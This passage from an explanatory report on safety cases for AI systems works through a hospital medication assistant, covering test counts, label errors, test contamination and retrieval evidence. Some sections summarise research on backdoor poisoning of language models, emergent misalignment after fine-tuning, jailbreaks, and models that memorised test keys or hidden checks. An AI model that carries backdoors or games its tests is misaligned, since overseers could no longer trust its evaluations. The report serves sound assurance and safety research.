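That makes about 70,000 tests, more than 23 times as many as for the whole assistant. At each stage, the stricter failure rate multiplies the number of tests by four, and the smaller doubt accounts for most of the remaining increase. A single run of the whole assistant exercises all four stages, so testers who record what each stage did could use the same 17,500 runs for all of them, though that is still almost six times as many runs as they would need to test only the assistant as a whole.

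Dividing the allowed failure rate and doubt equally among the stages is rarely best. Tests of the serving stage take little effort, because a program can compare the answer that left the model with the one on the ward's screen. The hospital could limit the serving stage to a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 and a doubt of 0.5%, which would take about 106,000 automatic comparisons. Each of the other stages would then need about 13,300 tests instead of 17,500.

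These totals assume that no test fails. If one or two tests failed, the hospital would need more tests to support the same claim. It also could not fix the fault, delete the failed question and keep the remaining results as evidence, because the repaired assistant is a different system.

### What splitting still buys

The clearest benefit of measuring each stage separately is diagnosis. A test of the whole assistant might show that 9.8% of answers are wrong, but not which stage to spend money on. Comparing the stage rates shows that the search is the largest source of failure. Halving its failures would raise the chain's success rate from 90.2% to 92.6%, whereas perfect serving would raise it only to 90.3%.

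Splitting the safety case by stage also lets people reuse evidence. A second hospital that adopted the same model could rely on the existing tests of how faithfully the model uses passages, if the hospital's own search delivered the kind of passages that the contract assumes. The hospital would still need new evidence about its documents and search. A supplier could likewise test a model once for many customers, but it would have to state the assumptions clearly enough for each customer to check them.

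The third benefit is that retesting takes less work. Vin and colleagues point out that any change to a system invalidates earlier tests of the whole, but a team with contracts has to retest only the components that changed. The saving depends on how much of the pharmacists' time each test takes. A new search engine needs 17,500 tests, more than the 3,000 for the whole assistant, but a program can check whether the search found the right passage once pharmacists have marked it, and the hospital can reuse those marks for every later search engine. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to judge a finished answer, 3,000 whole-assistant tests take 100 hours of pharmacists' time after every change.

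A team can also divide the work by conditions instead of stages, which can bring a large gain. Vin and colleagues simulated an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, then uses the middle of the three readings. They assumed that the radar is accurate when the other car is wide enough and the laser is accurate in clear air. When both conditions hold, at least two readings are accurate, so the middle one must be accurate even if the camera's is wrong. They proved this with Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs.

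Those conditions covered 35% of the simulated situations, so the team could spend all its testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours of simulation, it could show that the system keeps its distance at least 94.59% of the time, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system. The combined method passed 91.55% within 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall, the proofs covered 53% of situations and raised the lower bound from 99.61% to 99.81%, which about halves the failure rate that the evidence leaves possible.

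These results depend on the assumptions about the sensors, which stand in for manufacturers' guarantees. If a real radar does not meet its guarantee, the proof remains correct but no longer applies to the car. The team spent significant time writing the proofs for the braking system by hand, but an AI coding tool wrote the ones for the drone in a few minutes. The Lean software checks both kinds in the same way, so the hospital would not have to trust the tool that wrote its proofs. It would still have to find something provable, perhaps the handling of questions that ask for a standard adult dose, if an ordinary program can copy the answer from an approved table.

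### Joining test results with scope and label errors

Stage rates also depend on test data that may contain mistakes, and on the assumption that people use the system only as intended. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) includes both problems in one calculation. Its example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The component is allowed to miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and the target confidence in this limit is 99.99%.

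With 100,000 test images that all contain a stop sign, 0.2% would be 200 misses. The high confidence level leaves less room, so the component passes only with fewer than 149. This simple test assumes that every label is right and the car never leaves the intended conditions. Kläs and colleagues relax these assumptions with the bound

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} \le p_{\text{test}}\,(1 - p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{caught}}) + p_{\text{out}}\,(1 - p_{\text{noticed}}).$$

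Here $p_{\text{test}}$ is the upper limit on the miss rate that the tests support, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share of use outside the intended conditions. The component has a monitor that catches a share $p_{\text{caught}}$ of misses, and another check notices a share $p_{\text{noticed}}$ of the use outside those conditions. (Strictly, $p_{\text{caught}}$ should apply only to use within the conditions, but the difference is negligible here.)

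Nobody can test every situation outside the intended conditions, so the bound counts all use outside them as failure unless the system detects it. In the example, 0.05% of use falls outside these conditions. Half of that is because the car has crossed the German border, which a location check detects 99% of the time. The monitor caught 85 of about 200 misses in testing, but the team assumes it catches only 30%, to allow for chance.

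The last factor is wrong labels. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, in the worst case each one hides a miss, so the team subtracts 0.1 percentage points from the permitted rate.

| What the argument includes | Highest permitted $p_{\text{test}}$ | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| The monitor as well | 0.21% | 0.11% |
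| The location check as well | 0.25% | 0.15% |

With tests only, the wrong labels mean that the component must stay below 64 misses instead of 149. A team can use the table to compare very different improvements. In this example, cleaning up the labels would help more than either run-time check.

The right-hand column is less cautious than it looks because it credits the monitor with catching 30% of all misses, including those that wrong labels hide. The monitor's tests cannot include these hidden misses, which may be the hardest cases. If the monitor catches none of them, the limit in the third row falls from 0.11% to about 0.07%.

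For the hospital, the intended conditions are questions about medicines that its documents cover, and the labels are the pharmacists' model answers. If pharmacists have made a mistake in 1 model answer in 1,000, the allowance for wrong labels uses up the whole target of 1 wrong answer in 1,000, and no number of perfect test results can support the claim. Two pharmacists would then have to check each model answer separately, or the hospital would have to accept a weaker claim.

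Kläs and colleagues advise against including advanced monitors for unfamiliar input in the calculation. A team can measure how often such a monitor rejects good input, but it cannot measure how much unfamiliar input the monitor catches, because it has no representative sample of everything unfamiliar. They still recommend installing one as a last line of defence. The estimate of $p_{\text{out}}$ also depends partly on expert judgement, and a bad guess can affect the result more than thousands of careful tests.

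### Weighting failures by how people use the system

As with the airport sign detector, the assistant's failure rate depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 2% of questions about ordinary adult doses, 10% of those about failing kidneys and 30% of those about children. A test set with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 14%. On an adult ward where the three kinds make up 80%, 15% and 5% of questions, the rate is 4.6%. On a children's ward with shares of 10%, 10% and 80%, it is 25.2%.

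Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, turn this weighting into a method for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. They divide the possible inputs into many small cells and calculate

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\lambda_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong.

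The method has four steps. Engineers first make the cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They then estimate each cell's weight from data collected in use. Next, they test many slightly different inputs in each cell to estimate its error rate. Finally, they add up the weighted error rates and their uncertainty. This method uses more information than an ordinary accuracy test because it also covers small variations around each known example.

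Dong and colleagues tried the method on three artificial data sets in which each input is a point in a square:

| Data set | Error on test data | Average over cells | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting raises the estimate by nearly two thirds, because the model makes most of its mistakes in a region where inputs are common. But the weighted and unweighted estimates are both far below the error on test data. If the test data are representative of use, that error is also an estimate of $\lambda$, so the difference needs an explanation.

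The treatment of empty cells may explain the gap. When a cell contains no known example, the method takes the model's most common prediction there as the correct label, so a cell where the model is consistently wrong looks almost perfect. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is largest with sparse data, at almost a factor of ten, and smallest with dense data. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails in regions where the model performs very badly, and suggest asking people to label more examples.

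The reported uncertainty also needs checking. For the main example, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The paper's formula uses the square root of the variance, which would put the bound at about 0.88%. Either the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations or the bounds are too low.

Photographs have too many possible cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues compress the images to a few numbers, estimate the weights from those, and test a random sample of small regions. They also link the result to the whole system, using a simulated underwater vehicle as an example. They draw a fault tree that leads from a misclassified object through bad navigation to a collision risk, then work back from a tolerable risk to the rate the classifier must meet. They suggest basing the tolerable risk on the performance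 of human divers and remote operators, but note that there is little data on this.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) combines the same weighting with contracts. The method gives a component a separate guarantee for each situation, such as rain at night, and updates each guarantee as data arrive from the field. Engineers can then see which situations still have little evidence, whereas a single average would hide those gaps. Herd and colleagues tested the method on one component at a time and left combining several components' contracts for future work.

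*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends weighting by use to language models. It also calculates the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, which can be more useful to a hospital than a failure rate. If the assistant gets 1 answer in 1,000 wrong and receives 500 questions a day, the chance of a day without a wrong answer is about 61%. The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. If the assistant remembers earlier questions, one mistake can lead to another, and the calculation no longer applies.

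### A framework that combines the evidence automatically

Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes software that would build and update much of a safety case automatically. The Composable Assurance Framework records each piece of evidence as an assertion with six parts. For the hospital's search, one might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Property identifier | `Retrieval.Recall@5` |
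| Description | The search puts the right passage among its first five results |
| Metric | Share of test questions for which it does so |
| Value | 0.95 |
| Evidence | A hash of the search software and a link to the test log |
| Context | Document collection, software versions and settings |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. The hospital can use it to check that the software on its wards is the software it tested, though not that the test was a good one. This is probably the most immediately useful part of the framework, because it lets a program verify one of the assumptions about serving.

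Three rules then combine the assertions. Propagation carries a property through a change, such as an update to the documents. The type of claim may also have to change. For example, the claim that a data set contains no personal information may have to become a claim about how well the trained model resists attempts to extract its training data, which has to be measured. Aggregation combines claims about components that work side by side. For two models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests taking 0.6 as a cautious value for the pair. Dependency makes one claim conditional on others, so that a search result counts only if the training run finished properly.

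Zhao's main example is a chatbot that answers from documents. Its 8,000 original documents have an accuracy of 0.95, and an update adds 2,000 from a less reliable source with an accuracy of 0.80. Propagation gives the new collection

$$\frac{0.95 \times 8{,}000 + 0.80 \times 2{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.92.$$

Before release, a deployment gate compares the assertions with a written policy and blocks any version that fails to meet it. After release, software checks the answers to a sample of 1,000 live questions. An error rate of 3% or more alerts the engineers, and a rate above 4% makes the system return to its previous version. In the example, the rate rises from 2% to 5%, which triggers both the alert and the return to the previous version. Zhao presents this as a proof of concept. The figures are illustrative, and the paper reports no measurements from a working chatbot.

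The value of 0.92 is correct as an average over documents, but users do not consult documents evenly. A hospital often adds guidelines because staff have started to use a new medicine, so the new documents may attract most of the questions. If 60% of queries lead to them, the accuracy that users meet is

$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.80 = 0.86.$$

A policy that required 0.90 would allow this update, but users would get less than 0.90 if more than a third of queries reached the new documents. Weighting by queries would solve this problem if the hospital can predict the queries.

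The rule for models that vote can fail more badly. Suppose three classifiers each get three cases out of five right:

| Case | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Each classifier is right on 60% of cases, but if those that are wrong choose the same wrong answer, the majority can be right on only 40%. The supposedly cautious minimum of 60% is therefore too high. The hospital could not detect this from the three separate scores, so it would have to test the vote itself or use a bound that allows for the worst pattern of errors.

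The dependency rule has a logical gap. Zhao defines a truthful system with the formula

$$\text{truthful} \Rightarrow \text{accurate data} \land \text{good retrieval}.$$

This makes accurate data and good retrieval necessary for truthfulness, but not sufficient. The deployment gate treats them as sufficient, because it is meant to establish that the system is truthful by verifying those two conditions. The hospital's assistant could pass with accurate documents and an excellent search even if its model misread half the passages. The missing claim is that the model uses the passages faithfully, which has a rate of 97% in the example chain.

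A gate that only passes or fails each stage loses the numbers needed to combine the stages, even when every necessary claim is in place. If four stages each just meet a 90% threshold, the whole chain could work only 60% of the time by the adding rule, or about 66% if each rate is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. The policy therefore also needs a threshold for the whole chain.

The rollback has its own problems. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain 30 or more errors about 2% of the time, so daily samples would produce a false alert roughly every 50 days. That is tolerable, but a sample of that size is far too small to detect a rare and dangerous error becoming three times as common, say from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Zhao also suggests that the rise to 5% probably came from users asking about topics the documents did not cover well. If so, returning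 to the previous version would not add the missing documents, and the assistant might keep making the same mistakes.

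## Experiments on data and training evidence

Every rate in a calculation about the whole chain comes from a test. If the answer key is wrong, or the model has already seen the questions, the rate is wrong, and the hospital can't correct it by combining it carefully with others. Recent experiments measure how often these problems occur and how much they change the results, and suggest which evidence a reviewer should ask for.

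### Errors in the answer key

The hospital needs correct answers to train and test its model. MedCalc-Bench, a public medical test set, gives some idea of how often such answers are wrong. In this test, a model reads notes about a patient and calculates a standard medical score, such as the risk of bleeding. To produce the reference answers, language models picked out facts from the notes and short programs calculated the scores.

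Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the 1,047 test answers in three steps:

1. A newer language model checked each answer five times, with the original working in view. In 279 cases (26.6%), at least four of the five checks found a likely error.
2. The same model worked out each score again without seeing the old answer. It reached a stable result for 887 questions. For 286 of them it either disagreed with the old answer or found that the notes did not allow a calculation.
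3. Three physicians worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10.

Some of the errors were basic. One reference answer used an impossible value for albumin, a blood protein, apparently because the language model had confused it with haemoglobin. One program counted part of a coma score twice.

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test answers are probably wrong or impossible to calculate. "At least" seems a little strong, because this figure counts all 286 disputed answers as errors, and the physicians agreed with the original answer in a fifth of the cases they reviewed. If that share held for all the disputes, about 22% of the answers would be wrong. But the 160 questions without a stable result may be the hardest and contain more errors. The close match between the first two steps is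 weak support for either figure, since the same language model did both.

A second audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026), found and fixed more than 20 errors in the programs. A single error can make every answer from a program wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe also gave two models the scoring rules with each question, which raised their accuracy from about 52% to between 81% and 85%. The original test had largely measured whether models remembered the formulas. The hospital's assistant reads from documents, so a test without them would measure the wrong skill.

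Error rates vary greatly between data sets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated an average of at least 3.3% across ten test sets, while *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the items it examined from two sets of logic problems. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. When Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had people relabel KITTI, a widely used set of street images, for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), the number of labelled objects rose by 60%. Many of the new objects are tiny, and some lie in areas that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care". If only clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels high count, the missing ones amount to 2.4% of the original total. A carmaker must therefore decide which objects matter for safety before it can state an error rate.

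Penquitt and colleagues report that the new labels change scores but leave the ranking of detectors largely stable. In their KITTI results, however, the ranking did change, and the detector Grounding DINO moved from fourth of six to first. YOLOv8, a relative of SMIRK's detector, fell from 74.7 points to 26.7. Part of that drop is probably an unfair penalty, because YOLOv8 had learned from the original labels to ignore the "don't care" areas. Even so, a team using the new labels would have picked a different detector.

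Wrong reference answers in a test set often make a good model look worse than it is. On MedCalc-Bench, the original reference answers understate the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Developers get used to blaming the remaining failures on the test, so it would be a mistake to treat the understated accuracy as a safety margin. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned parts of 15 older test sets on which models had stopped improving. On most of these sets, more than half of the apparent failures came from bad questions or answers. The rest included real failures on very simple problems, which the test errors had hidden.

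To save effort, most auditors look where errors are likely. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key, so they missed any error in the key that every model reproduced. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which corrects a set of questions about long documents, acknowledges that its targeted search does not measure the overall error rate. Automatic tools also miss many errors. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed, and that even the best tools missed up to 66% of the errors.

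The hospital therefore needs a random audit as well as a targeted one. Suppose it has 3,000 test questions and wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the model answers are wrong. If three were wrong, an audit of a share $f$ of the set would miss all of them with probability about $(1-f)^3$. To get this probability below 5%, the pharmacists would have to check about 63% of the set, or 1,900 answers, and find no errors. That is so much of the set that they might as well check all of it.

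### Questions that the model has already seen

Putting each example in only one data set is not enough, because different examples can share what the model memorises. SMIRK's team recognised this when it divided its human figures between data sets.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, demonstrate this with NAVSIM, a standard test for driving models. No test scene is also a training scene, but 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of one. The researchers redivided the data by area so that almost no test scene was near a training scene. They trained four models on each division and compared the two versions of each model, scored out of 100, on 7,941 scenes that neither version had trained on. The version trained on the original division had often been trained on other drives along the same streets.

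| Model | Trained on original division | Trained on division by area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP, which has no sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP cannot recognise a place, so its gap indicates how much of the difference comes from other changes in the training data. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot and 0.7 elsewhere. Some models drew roads that no camera could see. The averages understate the danger, because most of the gap came from scenes in which the model failed completely. The share of such scenes roughly doubled for both DiffusionDrive, from 5.4% to 10.6%, and DrivoR, from 2.7% to 5.5%.

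Whether this leakage invalidates the evidence depends on the claim. A driverless taxi that stays in one city will meet the same streets again, and what it has memorized about them may help until the lanes change. The original division could support a claim about that city, but not one about new places. Before Poh and colleagues measured the effect in driving, *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reported it in map-drawing models, with drops of more than 35 and 12 points on two data sets when they were divided by area.

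Language models have a more direct problem, because developers train them on web text that may contain the test itself. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test added. Up to about ten copies had little effect on scores, but scores jumped at around 100. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the advantage from contamination disappeared at every level they checked.

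A hospital should not rely on rewording test questions to check whether test material leaked into a model's training data, because the score may barely fall even if it did. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an invented fact, so a model not trained on that fact could only guess. He then trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Training on the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original tasks, and by almost as much (3.2 to 10.3) on reworded versions.

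The two results probably differ because of what the models had to remember. Schaeffer's models had to reproduce a whole worked solution, whereas Singh's only had to link a name to a value, which they could still do after the rewording. Recalling the dose of a medicine is much more like Singh's tasks. If the score falls after rewording, the hospital has reason to suspect a leak, but a stable score does not rule one out.

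Controlling who sees the questions and when gives better evidence. The pharmacists can write the verification questions after training has ended and store them where the developers cannot read them. A dated access log would then support the claim directly, so nobody would have to guess from the model's answers what it was trained on.

### What a gap in coverage costs

Engineers can measure how much harm a gap in the training data does by removing one kind of example and retraining the model.

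Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh's scenes from the training data. Two models then lost about 11 points on test scenes from Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so some of the loss is unrelated to recognising places. Pittsburgh provides about a fifth of the test scenes, so the overall score would have fallen by only two or three points. A reviewer who saw only that score could easily miss a serious weakness in one city.

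The evidence is mixed. Poh and colleagues cite an earlier study that removed the Pittsburgh data and found no drop in DrivoR's performance, using a test in which software redraws some scenes from new viewpoints. The measured effect of a data gap can therefore depend on the test, so the safety case should rely on a test close to the intended use.

The hospital could train a version of its model without any questions about children's doses and then test it on those questions. A small drop in performance would suggest that the model can handle kinds of questions missing from its training data. A large drop would mean that the training data need examples from every ward and group of medicines, or that the assistant should refuse questions outside the groups it was trained on.

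### Why a percentage is weak evidence against tampering

Provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to them, matters even when everyone is honest. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared the answers of 114 models on seven test sets to find questions on which stronger models were more likely to be marked wrong. They found that makers of new test sets had copied faulty answers from older ones without checking them. A hospital that knows which public sets its questions came from can look for corrections to those sets instead of having to rediscover each error.

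Deliberate tampering is harder to deal with. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments on it by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text to create a backdoor that would make the model produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared.

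The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the training text, but in this study success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share. The same pattern held in fine-tuning when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

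Suppose a supplier promises that no more than 0.01% of its training text comes from untrusted sources. The largest model in the study learned from about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a poisoned document contained about 1,680. The promise would allow

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 260{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}680} \approx 15{,}500$$

such documents, about 60 times as many as the attack needed. Inspecting a random sample would not help much either. If the ordinary documents were of similar length, the supplier would have to read nearly 1.9 million of them for a 95% chance of meeting even one of the 250, and then recognise it.

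A percentage is still a sensible limit for honest mistakes, which are usually scattered and roughly average out. But an attacker chooses where to put the bad examples and can make them all teach the same thing. For tampering, the useful evidence is who could add or change a document, and whether anybody could do so without leaving a record. The hospital can provide this evidence for its few thousand fine-tuning examples, since pharmacists can approve each one and a program can detect later changes, but nobody can provide it for text from the whole web.

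A safety case should account for the study's limits. Souly and colleagues tested simple effects, and further training on clean text weakened one of them somewhat. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. However, their models behaved normally without the trigger, which confirms that ordinary tests can miss a backdoor.

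### Training the same model twice

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in the seed can get the same test score but behave differently on inputs outside the test. Researchers call this underspecification, because the data and the test together do not determine which model training produces.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained in the same way fail on different jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It also cites findings that changing the random seed alters a model's overall harmfulness, even when the fine-tuning data are harmless. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports results for three ways of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, with two seeds for each. The share of harmful outputs differed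 by up to 2.3 percentage points between seeds, and the share of harmless requests refused differed by up to 8 points.

Training with two random seeds can show that results vary, but not by how much. If one training run in five produced an unacceptable model, two runs would both produce acceptable models 64% of the time. To be 95% confident that at least nine runs in ten are acceptable, a team would need 29 runs without a bad one, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$, and few hospitals could pay for that many.

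The hospital can test the model it will release, so it does not need a claim about every model its training method could produce. It would need that broader claim only if it wanted to retrain the model and keep the old test results, and testing the new model would usually take less work than supporting the claim.

Language models also choose their words partly at random. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites a study in which this randomness changed the model's decision to refuse or comply on about a quarter of prompts, on average. If the assistant leaves out a kidney warning one time in five, a single test will miss the problem 80% of the time, and ten tests will all miss it about 11% of the time. The pharmacists should therefore ask the most dangerous questions repeatedly, with the settings the nurses will use.

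### What fine-tuning can undo

A supplier's safety results may not hold after a hospital fine-tunes the supplier's model. The best-known evidence for this is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The flawed code alone did not cause this, because the effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a security class.

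In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced similar behaviour by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. Their data sets were full of bad advice, and a few mistaken doses among thousands of good answers may well not have this effect. But the possibility that they could gives the hospital another reason to check its training answers, and a reason to test the fine-tuned model on subjects other than medicine.

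Ordinary fine-tuning can also shift the balance between refusing too much and refusing too little. In *Safety for Whom?*, further training sometimes reduced unnecessary refusals while making the model comply with more harmful requests. A team that tracked only unnecessary refusals would have seen steady improvement. The paper therefore recommends using both kinds of error to decide when to stop training, instead of assuming that the last version is the best.

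The hospital can gather suitable evidence for this claim by running the same safety tests on the supplier's model and on its own fine-tuned version, then investigating anything that got worse. It does not need to see the supplier's data to do this.

### Testing a data control through the trained model

A team can use a log to show that it filtered or corrected its data, but not that this made the model safer. To find that out, the team has to train one model on the changed data and another on the original data, then compare their safety.

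*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of filtering pretraining data. The researchers removed text about dangerous biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not visibly harm their other abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a claim about filtered training data does not cover what a search might later add to the prompt.

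Ye and colleagues ran a similar comparison for label errors. They trained two copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, rewarding one for matching MedCalc-Bench's original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. On the 50 questions that physicians had answered, the copy trained on recalculated answers scored 51.9% and the other scored 38.4%, a gap of 13.5 points. The gap was 8.7 points on all 887 questions with recalculated answers and about one point on related medical tests.

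The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is less certain. The 50 questions were among the most disputed, so the choice of answers mattered more than it would for other questions. The test on 887 questions used the recalculated answers as its key, which favours the copy trained on answers from the same source. Ye and colleagues also compared only one run of each kind. Their margin of error comes from successive versions within those runs and does not include the effect of a new seed. The hospital could run the same experiment on its own corrected answers, preferably with several seeds and a test that pharmacists have marked independently.

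### When a buyer cannot see the supplier's data

The hospital probably bought its model from a company that will not show its training data. The hospital can still ask for records of where the data came from, how the company filtered them and who could change them. An independent auditor may be able to inspect what the company will not show the hospital. The records are useful, but unless someone outside the company has checked them, they are only the company's account of its own work.

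If the supplier publishes the model's parameters, the buyer can also look for traces of test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a method in which the tester gives the model a few test questions, lets it keep writing after its answer, and counts any other questions from the same test that it writes out in full with their answers. The paper reports results for four models and 20 test sets. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of a well-known set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in the original, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9%.

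The paper then marks every leaked question as wrong, which lowers ERNIE's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first of the four models to last. This penalty exaggerates the problem. On the science test OpenBookQA, for instance, ERNIE's score drops from 98.6 to 14.2, but only 14.6% of the questions had not leaked, so the model got about 97% of those right. ERNIE may therefore be capable even though its test score is worthless. The method also cannot rule out leakage, since a model can have learned from a question without being able to recite it.

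A buyer can sometimes detect this kind of memory without access to the parameters. In the same paper, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a tune for four voices. When asked to list its instructions, it included the exact range of each voice, which the hidden test checked but the instructions had never mentioned. Land and Bikel used errors in an answer key for a similar purpose. One model agreed with the key on 78% of the questions where the key was probably wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the key, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the test. The hospital could try this on medical questions by using the known errors in MedCalc-Bench, although two models can also make the same mistake independently.

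None of these checks can show that a bought model has no backdoor, because the buyer would have to guess the trigger. The hospital should state this in its safety case and limit the harm a backdoor could do. A separate program that compares every dose with an approved table would catch a wrong dose whatever caused it. The hospital should also require the supplier by contract to keep the version fixed and announce any change, because its tests apply only to the version it tested.

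For the hospital's assistant, the claims and evidence could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacists' model answers are correct | Two pharmacists answer each question separately; a third audits a random sample | The audit finds more errors than the case allows, or a guideline changes |
| The test questions are separate from the training data | Pharmacists write them after training ends; a log records who opens them | A developer sees them, or the model recites one |
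| The data cover the assistant's intended use | Separate results for each ward and group of medicines; a trial that leaves one group out of training | Nurses start asking a kind of question that the tests lack |
| The hospital knows the origin of its fine-tuning data | A named approver and source for each example; a program that detects changes | An example has no record, or its contents no longer match the record |
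| The released model behaves safely | Tests of that exact version, with dangerous questions repeated | Any retraining, even on the same data |
| Fine-tuning did not weaken the supplier's safeguards | The same safety tests before and after, including subjects outside medicine | A result gets worse without an explanation, or the hospital fine-tunes again |
| The supplier's model is suitable although its data are secret | Supplier's records, an outside audit, private tests and an independent dose check | The supplier changes the model, or the dose check stops working |

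## Experiments on retrieval evidence

The hospital may never see the training data for its supplier's model, but it can read every document the assistant searches, so evidence about retrieval is easier to collect than evidence about training. The hospital also needs a lot of this evidence, because retrieved passages can change both what a model answers and which requests it refuses.

### From a document to an answer

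Retrieval takes six steps:

1. Software splits each document into passages, often about a paragraph long.
2. It builds an index, which lists the words in each passage or stores numbers that represent its meaning.
3. When a nurse asks a question, the software searches the index for matching passages.
4. It ranks the matches and keeps the best few.
5. It places those passages in the prompt, together with the question and the standing instructions.
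6. The model writes an answer, or states that the passages do not contain one.

Before any of these steps, the hospital needs a claim that the documents in the collection are correct and current, and that somebody with authority approved each one. The claim must also cover the index, because a withdrawn guideline can stay in an index that nobody has rebuilt. Steps 1 to 5 need a claim that the search finds the necessary passages and delivers them whole to the model. Step 6 needs claims that the answer follows the passages and that the assistant declines to answer when they are insufficient.

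### Measuring the search and the answer

The usual measure of a search is recall at $k$:

$$\text{recall at } k = \frac{\text{needed passages among the first } k \text{ results}}{\text{all needed passages}}.$$

Suppose a nurse asks about an antibiotic for a patient who has failing kidneys and takes a blood thinner. The documents contain three passages that matter: the usual dose, the reduction for failing kidneys and a warning about the blood thinner. If the first five results include only the first two, recall at 5 is 2/3, or 67%. (The search measure in the Composable Assurance Framework's example assumes one right passage per question, so it could count this as a success.)

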